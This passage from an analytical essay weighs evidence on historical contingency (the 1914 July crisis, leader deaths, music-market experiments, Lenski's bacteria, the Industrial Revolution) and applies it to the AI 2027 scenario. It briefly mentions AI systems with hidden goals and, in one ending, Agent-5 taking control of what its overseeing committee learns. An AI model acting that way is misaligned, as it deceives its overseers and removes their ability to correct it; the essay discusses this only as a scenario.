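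Lebow answers that suitable pretexts do not always arrive when leaders want them. McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, compared Viet Cong attacks to streetcars, because he could count on another coming along when he needed a reason to bomb North Vietnam. Lebow thinks leaders could not have counted on another pretext like Sarajevo. German leaders had turned down several opportunities for war since 1905, and in 1913 their chief of staff had warned that the public would not support a war that Austria provoked against a conciliatory opponent. This record also counts against Schroeder's argument, because the powers had contained two Balkan wars in the two years before Sarajevo.

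How much Sarajevo mattered therefore depends on how long the danger of a great-power war would have lasted. Suppose that if the archduke had lived, the chance of war would have been one in five each year. The total chance would be about 49 per cent if the danger passed after three years, as Lebow expects, and about 89 per cent if it lasted ten. If we count the war that did happen as a 100 per cent chance, saving the archduke lowers the chance by about 51 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second.

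Lebow thinks the danger would have passed once Germany's old plan became hopeless and it had to adopt a defensive one. Levy thinks Germany would have attacked before that happened. Documents can't show what German leaders would have done in 1916, and historians still disagree after a century of research. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, quote the historian Paul Kennedy's complaint that strategists can draw conclusions from 1914 to suit any hypothesis they already hold. The evidence that the assassination was necessary for war that summer is much stronger than the evidence that it was necessary for a great war to happen at all.

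Avoiding war in 1914 would not have guaranteed a happier century. Lebow sketches one future in which Europe prospers and its empires gradually become democratic, and another in which an authoritarian Germany dominates the continent and fights a nuclear-armed cold war against Britain and America. He offers both because it would be inconsistent to argue that the outbreak of war was contingent and then treat what came next as fixed.

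### What happens when experts spell out the alternatives

These tests depend on the reliability of expert judgement. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied that judgement in professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked firm explanations were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome their theory explained had nearly gone the other way.

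Tetlock and Lebow then tested whether thinking about alternatives could change experts' minds. One experiment was about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. One group of experts judged how inevitable the course of the crisis had been. A second group answered the same questions after reading about three points where events could have gone differently. A third group read about the same three points and also received three arguments that each alternative was plausible. Experts who received more detail judged the crisis to be more contingent.

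The experts also estimated probabilities for each day from 16 to 29 October. Some judged the chance of a peaceful ending and the chance of all the more violent endings combined. These two figures should add up to 100 per cent, and on average they came to only slightly more. Other experts judged the violent endings in six categories, according to whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, how many people died, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Those six figures and the chance of peace added up to well over 100 per cent. A similar exercise on the rise of Western power showed the same pattern.

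Someone might, for example, give peace a 70 per cent chance and violence 30 per cent. If then asked about six kinds of violence one at a time, the same person might think each deserves at least 10 per cent. Each estimate seems modest, but together they put violence at 60 per cent or more. Adding the 70 per cent for peace gives at least 130 per cent, when the total can't exceed 100.

A total above 100 per cent shows that some of the estimates are too high, but not which ones. Nobody knows how likely nuclear war was in 1962. Hindsight bias may have made the peaceful ending seem more likely than it was. If so, spelling out the alternatives would have corrected one mistake as well as introducing another. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that good judgement requires asking both why things happened as they did and how else they could have gone, and then adjusting the answers until they are consistent.

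A detailed scenario of the future has a similar effect to the third group's instructions, because it describes a possible course of events and gives reasons to find each step plausible. Every added detail makes the exact sequence less likely but can make it feel more likely, much as imagining a Carter victory made one seem more likely in John Carroll's experiment. If readers of *AI 2027* conclude that a disaster of this kind has a 40 per cent chance, the story's detail may have raised their estimate.

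They may also have been too confident before they read it. Someone who has only considered the vague possibility that "AI goes wrong" may have overlooked several realistic ways it could happen, just as experts who judged all violent endings together may have overlooked some of them. The missile crisis experiment suggests a check that readers can make before settling on a probability for the committee's story. They can give the same attention to other futures, such as a gradual handover of power without any vote, a treaty that holds, or years of slower progress, and then make all the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

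## What leader deaths and repeated experiments show

Historians studying July 1914 have only one case to examine. Some researchers avoid this problem by collecting many cases in which luck decided who held power. Others run the same process several times to see whether it ends the same way. Both methods show how much an outcome varies without relying on expert judgement, but they work only for outcomes researchers can measure, such as economic growth, song downloads or what a bacterium can eat.

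### Leaders who died in office

A bad economy can bring down a leader, so when the economy changes course under the next one, as it often does, that doesn't show that the new leader caused the change. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, which can happen whatever the state of the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders who held power between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data to use. They compared each country's average growth in income per person in the five years before the death with the five years after.

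The variance of changes in growth was 31 per cent higher around these deaths than at other times. If leaders made no difference, it would have been about the same. From this extra variation, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After five years, that would make the country about 8 per cent richer than under an average leader. As a check, they repeated the comparison with dates five and six years before the deaths, and the extra variation disappeared.

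Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the average change was close to zero. One of the sharpest rises came in Mozambique, where income per person shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor turned to free markets and made peace with the rebels, though another leader might also have had to do both once Soviet support ended.

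Jones and Olken then used a standard rating of political institutions to separate autocracies from democracies, which they could do for 51 of the deaths.

| Leaders | Deaths | Extra variance in growth changes | Effect of a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 31% | 1.5 points a year |
| Autocrats | 29 | 62% | 2.1 points a year |
| Democrats | 22 | None | None detected |

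The effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties, although there were only nine of them. Jones and Olken concluded that individual leaders matter where institutions are too weak to restrain them. They found no effect in the poorest countries, perhaps because even a dictator can do little with a government that can barely collect taxes.

The result for democracies is less certain than it looks. With only 22 deaths, the study could have missed a modest effect. The test also compares leaders with their successors, so it can't detect a leader's influence if the two govern alike. When a prime minister dies and a colleague from the same party takes over, growth may stay the same because the replacement pursues similar policies, even if prime ministers have plenty of power.

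This makes the study a fair test of Plekhanov's argument about substitution, since someone replaced each leader. In autocracies, the replacements often did a noticeably better or worse job. Plekhanov could still answer that a few years of faster growth are a detail and leave a society's general direction unchanged.

Even around these deaths, about three quarters of the variance in growth changes was variation that countries experience anyway, so it is very hard to tell which leaders made the difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution and found that few had a statistically significant effect. There is good evidence that leaders matter for growth, but usually not enough to credit a particular president with a particular boom.

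### Assassins who missed

On 8 November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared narrow escapes like this one with assassination attempts that succeeded. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, because assassins are more likely to strike in troubled countries. But once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies depends largely on luck.

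In "Hit or Miss?", Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target. A move towards democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. They found no comparable effect for democratic leaders. Successful assassinations also tended to make small armed conflicts worse. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the failed attempts, since a dictator who survives one has reason to tighten control.

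The thirteen-point increase is a rare measurement of how much an event changes a probability, but it is an average. It could mean that every autocrat's death makes democracy slightly more likely, or that about one death in eight causes a transition to democracy and the rest change nothing. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so they neither prove nor rule out that a single assassination determined some country's future.

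### Inbred monarchs

Modern leaders usually have to win office, so a structural historian can argue that circumstances selected them. Hereditary monarchs are a better test because they inherited their thrones regardless of talent. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800.

Ottinger and Voigtländer took their ratings of the monarchs' intellectual ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an American historian of the early twentieth century. Woods might have judged a king able simply because his reign went well, so they used the monarchs' inbreeding, which didn't depend on his judgment. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's minds, and nobody could work out how closely related a couple were. Charles II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and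 niece, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister because about half of his inbreeding came from marriages in earlier generations.

More inbred monarchs had lower ability on average, and their states did worse. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that a ruler one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by about 16 per cent over a reign and its urban population by about 14 per cent. Able rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles. The results were similar when the economists used only the inbreeding from earlier generations, so a political motive for the parents' marriage probably does not explain them. Woods's prejudices would also have worked against this finding, because he believed that marriages among successful dynasties produced better rulers.

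Where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited a monarch, ability made no detectable difference. In England, able rulers did better before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger. Inbreeding is a weak statistical tool for comparing limited monarchs with unlimited ones, so these estimates are imprecise. But the same pattern appears when Ottinger and Voigtländer compare inbreeding directly with changes in territory, and it agrees with the evidence from modern leaders' deaths. All these monarchs were eventful in Hook's sense because of the position they were born into, but a strong parliament seems to have reduced their influence.

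Ottinger and Voigtländer conclude that rulers shaped the map from which modern nation states emerged. But their figures cover one reign at a time, and much of the territory one ruler gained came from another ruler. They also found that a state's past performance did not predict how it would do next, so a good reign did not usually begin a run of them. Suppose a border moves by a random amount in each of ten reigns, the typical move is about the same size each time, and no later ruler deliberately moves the border back. Every ruler then has a permanent effect, but each accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in where the border ends up.

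### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can rerun a small market, which they can't do with a historical event such as the reign of Charles II. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They could rate each song they played and download it for free.

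Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used this group's downloads as a measure of each song's quality. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, all starting at zero downloads, and similar listeners. The worlds differed only in which listeners happened to arrive and in what order.

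Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, because the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in every world than among listeners who chose independently.

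Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different page layouts. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made it easier to follow the crowd. The gaps between hits and failures and the differences between worlds both grew. The researchers point out that anyone who saw just one world would find strong agreement about which songs were good, and could easily conclude that the hits had been predictable.

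In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking began to come true, but the very best songs gradually recovered. The reversal also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

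These experiments show that small accidents can grow through imitation, as the early draws do in Pólya's urn, but that differences in quality limit how much they grow. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who share their opinions. The experiments were also short, and none of the results was hard to reverse, since a listener who disliked the top song could download another.

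### Bacteria restarted from the freezer

In 1988, the American biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that made it possible, on a small scale, to replay the tape of life, which Stephen Jay Gould thought nobody could do. Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and gave them identical conditions. Every day, his laboratory moved a sample of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. It also regularly froze samples that researchers could later revive.

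The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. Their cells grew larger, and the same genes often changed, as National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* describes. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one flask began to use the citrate. About fifteen years later, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, reported that none of the other eleven populations had done the same.

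The bacteria in that flask may have had one extremely rare mutation, or an earlier change, harmless and unnoticed, may have made an ordinary mutation useful. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested both explanations in 2008 by reviving bacteria frozen at different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. The bacteria started with the genes they had at that point, and the food, temperature and routine stayed the same, but new mutations were left to chance. If a single rare mutation was enough, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to evolve the ability to use citrate.

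According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, a handful of citrate users appeared in the restarts from later samples, but none appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria frozen in the first 15,000 generations. The researchers concluded that a change by generation 20,000 had made citrate use more likely. If so, an important step came more than 11,000 generations before anyone could see its result, and even then most restarts produced no citrate users.

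Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute this reading. They gave another laboratory strain of *E. coli* citrate as its only food, and citrate users appeared within 100 generations. They also kept the glucose but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily, and citrate users appeared within two weeks. In their view, Lenski's daily transfers kept interrupting the process, and a broken gene in his strain made full use of citrate harder to evolve. They think the bacteria in most or all of the twelve flasks would have evolved it quickly if he had started with the other strain.

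Their experiments are strong evidence that citrate use is not a fluke for *E. coli* in general. They do less to explain why, under Lenski's own conditions, later bacteria were more likely to evolve it than earlier ones. Both findings can be right, because the innovation depended on one population's history under Lenski's strain and schedule but would have been easy with a different strain or schedule.

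### How far the results carry over to AI

Together, these studies suggest that individuals and accidents can change the course of events, sometimes by a large amount. How much they change it depends on how freely a leader can act and how strongly people imitate one another. None of the studies shows that a single decision determined a long-run outcome.

A leader's effect on growth is also the combined effect of thousands of decisions over several years, so the figures are weak evidence about a single meeting such as the one in *AI 2027*. They are a reason to look closely at who can act without anyone else's approval. Replacing one person on a ten-member committee whose members check one another would usually matter less than replacing an unchecked chief executive, unless the committee is narrowly divided. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite a 2014 finding by Clark, Murphy and Singer that chief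 executives matter less when a company has a clear governance structure. This suggests that the character of an AI company's head matters most where the board is weak.

Results on national growth are weak evidence about whether people will invent a technology. Mao's death in 1976 helped change how Chinese farmers worked, but tractors and fertiliser already existed. A country can do badly under one leader and later adopt technologies invented elsewhere. Large effects of leaders on growth are therefore compatible with Mechanize's claim that humanity will develop much the same technologies whoever is in charge. They are stronger evidence against the idea that it matters little who controls a technology once it exists.

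The music market is a closer match for competition between AI products, since companies often adopt the systems that other companies use. But listeners could hear a song before downloading it, which helped the best songs recover from a false ranking, whereas a buyer can't easily check whether an AI system has hidden goals. If a dangerous system takes an early lead and seems as useful as a safe one, buyers will have little reason to switch, so the lead could matter more than it did for the songs.

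In the bacterial experiments, the outcome depended on how varied the attempts were. Twelve flasks on the same schedule produced one population of citrate users in thirty years, while a different strain on a slower schedule produced them in two weeks. AI companies and universities try many methods at once, so if one laboratory misses or abandons a capability, another is likely to develop it, unless all the laboratories depend on the same earlier discovery.

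## Whether the Industrial Revolution could have failed or happened elsewhere

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. If a single event had decided whether the Industrial Revolution happened, that would be a strong precedent for a decisive moment in AI.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, when manufacturers started to spin cotton by machine in factories and, more gradually, to replace muscle, wind and water with coal-fired steam power. It widened the Great Divergence, in which parts of north-western Europe became much richer than China, India and the rest of the world.

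Earlier periods of growth had faded. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) calls them efflorescences, and his examples include the golden age of Holland and China under the Song dynasty. By one much-disputed estimate, Song China made about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, roughly twice what Britain made in 1780. Seven centuries later, most Chinese people still relied on hand tools, animals and firewood. British growth might have faded too, so historians have tried to explain why it didn't.

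### Coal, colonies, wages and ideas

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that until the late eighteenth century the Yangzi delta, the region around modern Shanghai, was about as prosperous as England. Both were running short of land, which supplied almost all their food, fuel and fibre. Pomeranz thought England escaped this shortage mainly through luck with coal and colonies. English coal lay close to cities and waterways, while China's largest deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta. English mines also tended to flood, so their owners had a reason to pay for steam pumps. Enslaved people in the Americas grew sugar and cotton for Britain, so it needed less of its own land for food and fibre.

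Pomeranz estimated how much extra land Britain would have needed to replace these goods.

| Goods | Replacement | Extra land needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar, 1831 | Food from English farms | 1.9–2.6 million acres |
| North American timber, about 1825 | European forest | Over 1 million acres |
| American cotton, 1830 | Wool | Over 23 million acres |
| American cotton, 1830 | Flax or hemp | 0.5 million acres |
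| Coal, about 1815 (E. A. Wrigley's estimate) | Firewood | 15 million acres |

If wool is the substitute for cotton, Britain would have needed more than 25 million acres to replace the American goods, compared with England's total area of about 32 million. With flax or hemp, it would have needed only about 4 million. Pomeranz had reasons to doubt that Britain could have grown that much flax, but Britain could also have bought more cotton from India or Egypt. The argument about colonies therefore depends heavily on which substitute for cotton is chosen.

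The argument about coal is stronger. According to Wrigley's figures, reproduced in *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), coal supplied half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850. But its share had reached half before anyone had built a practical piston steam engine, so people had come to depend on coal over generations.

The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that prices explain why the new machines appeared in Britain. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour or burned coal were worth buying there but not elsewhere. His main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. Allen estimated that a jenny earned its buyer about 38 per cent a year in Britain and 2.5 per cent in France, and would have lost money in India. Around 1790, Britain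 had some 20,000 jennies and France about 900. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at coal mines. They spread to other countries as engineers made them more efficient.

Allen's critics dispute his evidence on wages. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of English spinners' pay and found that it was low before the spinning jenny. High wages may also reflect more productive workers rather than more expensive labour. The English writer Arthur Young observed in 1790 that labour is "generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest". French evidence also suggests that workers' abilities mattered. Kelly (2015) compared 85 French departments in the late 1820s and found that the best predictor of industrial employment was human capability, as reflected in people's height, followed by access to water power.

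Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, explains the Industrial Revolution mainly by ideas. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People who have only a recipe soon run out of ways to improve it. By the eighteenth century, European scholars and craftsmen were sharing discoveries through letters, journals and societies, and many believed that useful knowledge could improve ordinary life. His best example is the steam engine, which relied on experiments with air pressure that began in Italy in the 1640s. *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (Mokyr 2002) treats industrialisation as a European achievement, and there is good evidence for this view, since Frenchmen invented chlorine bleaching, a process for making soda and the Jacquard loom. His argument is weakest for cotton, because a clever carpenter could have built a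 spinning jenny without any science.

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe grew rich because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire (reviewed in Koyama, 2021, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*). China reunited in the sixth century after a similar collapse, but European rulers remained weak and had to bargain with nobles, cities and the Church, which led to parliaments. Rulers also competed with one another, and a thinker in trouble with one could move to another's territory.

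Scheidel tested this by looking for small changes to history that would have produced a second European empire. The emperor Justinian's attempt to reconquer the west in the sixth century had perhaps the best chance, but even that was poor. By the time of Louis XIV and Napoleon, other states joined forces against anyone who came close. Koyama describes the decisive development as "a nonevent", the failure to restore the empire, so it had no date and nobody chose it.

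This account explains a long-standing difference between Europe and China, but not why industrialisation began in the eighteenth century. Italy was also divided into competing states, and according to estimates Koyama cites, Britain's income per person did not exceed that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. Yet the Italian cities did not industrialise. Koyama adds that nobody can yet say how much political division mattered.

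Much of this evidence is compatible. Political division could have protected Mokyr's inventors, and cheap coal could have given them something to work on. But scholars reached each explanation by looking for what was special about the place that industrialised, and almost any feature of that place can be made to look like a cause.

### Crafts and the race that history ran once

The British economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued in a well-known 1977 article that the question "why was England first?" cannot be answered. He had made the same argument in an earlier version, *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (Crafts 1975). Many historians thought two spinning machines had been decisive: James Hargreaves's jenny, from the 1760s, and Richard Arkwright's water frame, from 1769. Crafts treated invention as an uncertain search. Wages, demand and scientific knowledge affect how soon someone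 is likely to succeed, but luck also affects when they do.

He wrote this as an equation:

date of the decisive inventions = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

The Xs are features of an economy, the bs measure how much each feature matters, and e stands for chance. Estimating the bs requires many cases, but there was only one first industrial revolution. We therefore can't tell from the result which features helped England and which made no difference or even held it back.

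Crafts compared England's success with a football match in the 1932–33 FA Cup, when little Walsall beat Arsenal 2–0. A good reporter could explain how that happened on the day, but nobody would conclude that Walsall would usually win.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was. Suppose one historian thinks England had a 90 per cent chance of industrialising first, and another thinks it had a 50 per cent chance. England's success favours the higher figure by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. A reader who thought the two figures equally likely beforehand should now give the higher one a probability of about 64 per cent. England would have to win four independent races to push the odds past ten to one.

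France was a serious competitor. According to figures Crafts took from the economist W. W. Rostow, total production grew by 69 per cent in France between 1700 and 1780 and by 67 per cent in Britain. In 1780 France made more than twice as much iron as Britain and used about 50 per cent more cotton. But France had nearly three times as many people, so the average Briton used about twice as much cotton, partly because British spinners already had the new machines. French inventors had also come close to inventing Hargreaves's spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s.

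Crafts separated the question of why industrialisation began in England from the question of why it began in the eighteenth century. The second question might have a good answer. He did not think industrialisation was a fluke, or that France had the better chance. Suppose that in any year England and France each had a 3 per cent chance of making the decisive inventions and the rest of Europe had 1 per cent between them. The chance that somebody would succeed within fifty years would then be about 97 per cent, but England's chance of being first would be only about 43 per cent. Without England, the average wait would rise from about 14 years to 25.

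He also pointed out that early luck can compound, because one important invention can make the next more likely, as in Pólya's urn. Britain's clear lead in 1790 therefore doesn't prove that it had better prospects than France in 1740.

The historian David Landes objected in the 1990s that a change this large needed large causes. The best evidence for this is that Britain succeeded repeatedly. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709 and Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, half a century before the spinning jenny, so neither success could have resulted from an early lead in cotton. Each independent success makes it less likely that Britain won purely by luck. But coke smelting and the steam engine both came out of the coal trade, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

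Researchers can also respond to the shortage of cases by simulating them. In *Why England?* (2006), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth built a model in which the timing of industrialisation depends partly on chance, and ran it many times. They found that France had a below 25 per cent chance of industrialising before Britain, and that China had very little chance. This supports the view that Britain had a real advantage, but they had set up the model to match what happened in England. The model can show what follows from their assumptions about population and investment, but it does not add real cases.

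### William's invasion of 1688

Goldstone has made the most ambitious case that the Industrial Revolution depended on a single event. In 1688 the Dutch leader William of Orange assembled a fleet to invade England, then ruled by James II, a Catholic with little patience for Parliament. A storm drove the ships back in October, but in early November an east wind carried them down the Channel and kept James's navy near the Thames. William landed unopposed, and James fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, limited royal power, and granted freedom of worship to most Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England.

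According to Collins, Goldstone thinks that if the wind had been different, James would have kept his throne and restored Catholic, authoritarian rule. In Goldstone's view, England would then have lost the freedom that let experimental science and business flourish together, nobody would have built the steam engine, and the whole world would still depend on farming. He thinks the combination of engines, experimental science and educated craftsmen was unlikely to have developed anywhere but Britain.

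The start of this chain is highly contingent, as the storm in October shows. William was also nearly killed in Ireland in 1690, when a cannon shot grazed his shoulder the day before the Battle of the Boyne. There is also evidence for some of the later links. Newcomen was a Baptist, so he belonged to one of the groups that gained freedom of worship. Parliament began passing many more laws, and Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* argues that this was the most important result of the invasion. Before 1688, kings had often ended sessions early, and unfinished bills lapsed.

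The link from James to the end of English science is much weaker. Newton published his *Principia* in 1687, under James, with the approval of a Royal Society that James's brother had chartered. James also offered Dissenters toleration that year. He might have withdrawn it later, as Louis XIV did with French Protestants' toleration in 1685, but he would have had trouble enforcing a Catholic regime. Collins points out that James depended on the Protestant gentry to run the country and that English hostility to Catholicism had been growing for a century. Collins expects such a regime would have faced constant conflict and would not have lasted indefinitely.

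Collins also doubts that an industrial economy could have developed only in England. Networks of scientists existed across Europe, and he thinks some would eventually have worked with craftsmen and investors. The history of the steam engine supports both sides. Denis Papin, a French Protestant, described a working model of a piston engine in 1690 while teaching at Marburg in Germany. Religious intolerance had kept him out of France, as Goldstone would expect, but he found work in another country, as Collins would expect.

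However, "sooner or later" is too vague to settle the argument. If another country had industrialised thirty years later, the wind of 1688 would hardly have mattered to anyone alive today, but a delay of three hundred years would have mattered to nearly everyone since. There is excellent evidence that the invasion changed who governed England, but only thin evidence that it decided whether anyone would industrialise.

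### How the turning point moves with the measurement

If the political settlement after 1688 started modern growth, productivity should have begun to rise soon afterwards. Bouscasse and colleagues tested this with English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Plague roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each surviving worker had more land. Wages fell as the population recovered. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had not improved in between.

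Their method relies on a simple relationship:

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.7 × log labour

They estimated the 0.7 from the effect of the Black Death. With that value, wages should fall by about 38 per cent if the number of workers doubles and productivity stays the same. A smaller fall means productivity has risen.

By this measure, productivity growth was about zero until around 1600, almost a century before William's invasion. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a 60 per cent probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73 per cent probability that it began before 1680. Growth then rose only slightly, from 4.2 per cent a decade between 1640 and 1680 to 4.5 per cent a decade between 1680 and 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking for its causes in earlier developments, such as the Reformation, printing, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade, none of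 which happened in a single year.

Their result is evidence against growth having started in 1688, but the invasion could still have kept it going. In their model, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually double wages even before industrialisation. If productivity then stopped rising, wages would fall back over several centuries, so England's progress after 1600 could have turned out to be another temporary period of growth.

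The size of the later acceleration depends on what the model includes.

| Model | Growth per decade before the first break (about 1600) | From then to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, with land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The break is sharp in the top row but modest in the bottom row, although the history is the same. Steam power made production less dependent on land, and in the fullest model this is a structural change in the economy, not productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues also assumed a break in 1810 and used the data to date only the earlier one, so their work is not independent evidence for a turning point in 1810.

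Crafts and another economic historian, Knick Harley, had already made the Industrial Revolution look less sudden in the 1980s. Earlier estimates put growth in income per person at about 1.08 per cent a year between 1780 and 1801. Crafts cut this to 0.35 per cent, which reduced the total rise over those 21 years from about 25 per cent to 8. One reason was that the earlier estimates gave cotton too much weight. If cotton output grows by 10 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, the economy grows by 2.35 per cent when cotton is 15 per cent of it, but by only 1.45 per cent when cotton is 5 per cent. Slower growth after 1780 also means that Britain must have been richer before then, so some of the growth must have happened earlier.

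Steam was also slow to raise productivity, as Crafts (2014) notes in *Industrialization*. Even Newcomen's engine, the strongest candidate for a decisive invention, took more than a century to change the whole economy.

New income estimates for China have also moved the start of the Great Divergence. In *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, which covers 980 to 1850, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017) estimate that China was richer than Britain in about 1090, but that Britain had caught up by 1400 (quoted in Batson 2017, *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing*). They also find that by 1750 the gap between China and the richest parts of Europe was too large for regional differences within China to explain.

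Comparing all of China with a small, rich country is unfair to China, so the Yangzi delta is the better test. After correcting their data in response to a critic, Broadberry and colleagues concluded that the leading regions of China and Europe were about equal until the eighteenth century and began to diverge around 1700. Previous generations of historians had dated the divergence earlier than that. Pomeranz dated it later in 2000, but has since accepted an earlier date than he first proposed. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) trace north-western Europe's rise to the fourteenth century and add that incomes in the delta fell after 1700. The gap therefore opened partly because the delta became poorer.

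A rise in income from the fourteenth century is compatible with zero productivity growth until 1600, because the Black Death could make the average survivor richer without improving anyone's methods. A historian could defensibly date the start of modern growth to the fourteenth century, 1600 or the early nineteenth century, depending on whether the subject is income, productivity or industrial technology, but none of these dates corresponds to a single decision.

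### Contingency without a deciding moment

Tetlock, Lebow and Parker (2006), in *Unmaking the West*, asked a group of historians how easily small changes could have stopped the rise of the West. They concluded that many small changes could have done so before about 1500. After that, it became steadily harder to find a single change that would have been enough, and by the eighteenth century it would have taken several changes at once. After 1800, stopping the West's rise would have been virtually impossible. The historians did not all agree. Carla Gardina Pestana, a historian of the British Atlantic world, wrote a reply to Goldstone's chapter on 1688 that came to the opposite conclusion.

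The editors admit that their selection of events was neither random nor representative. They were also studying Western dominance, which an industrial revolution in Japan or China would have ended without preventing industrialisation. But the pattern they describe fits the other evidence well. Suppose the chance of an industrial revolution in Europe by 1900 rose from 20 per cent in 1500 to 95 per cent in 1800. That is a quarter of a percentage point in an average year, so an event twenty times as important as an average year would have moved it by five points. The outcome would have been open for centuries, and no single event would have come close to deciding it.

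The Industrial Revolution therefore gives little support to the idea that great transformations hinge on one choice. It is less directly relevant to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain builds a superintelligence within months in both endings. The vote affects what kind of system OpenBrain builds and who controls it. Tetlock and colleagues drew a similar distinction about the rise of the West, which they thought was virtually impossible to stop after 1800 but could easily have taken a kinder or crueller form.

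Industrialisation also left people time to correct its abuses. British factories employed young children for about fifty years before Parliament passed the first effective limits in 1833. Reformers could spend decades collecting evidence and losing votes because the machines could not interfere with their campaign. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 takes a few months to gain control over what the committee learns.

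## Whether a turning point can be recognised before it happens

A story that hinges on one decision is most useful if it helps people recognise that decision when it comes, but there is a general reason to doubt that any story can do this. If the long-run outcome depends on small accidents, naming the decisive moment in advance seems to require predicting those accidents, which nobody can do. If it doesn't, prediction is easier, but the moment matters less because events would probably have gone the same way without it.

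This dilemma is too neat, because it treats four different forecasts as one:

- that a window for a decisive choice will open
- when it will open
- who will hold the choice
- what they will choose.

An accident can make the outcome of a turning point hard to predict even when everyone knows the choice is coming. On 7 November 2000, American voters chose between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The law had fixed the date long before, and polls had shown for weeks that the race was close. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A confusing ballot paper in one county probably lost Gore more votes than that. In Sarajevo, by contrast, an accident helped to start the crisis, so nobody could have known the date in advance.

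| What an informed observer could have forecast a year ahead | US election, 2000 | July crisis, 1914 | East German revolution, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a window would open | Yes | Probably, since many people expected another crisis | Hardly anyone did |
| When | To the day | No | No |
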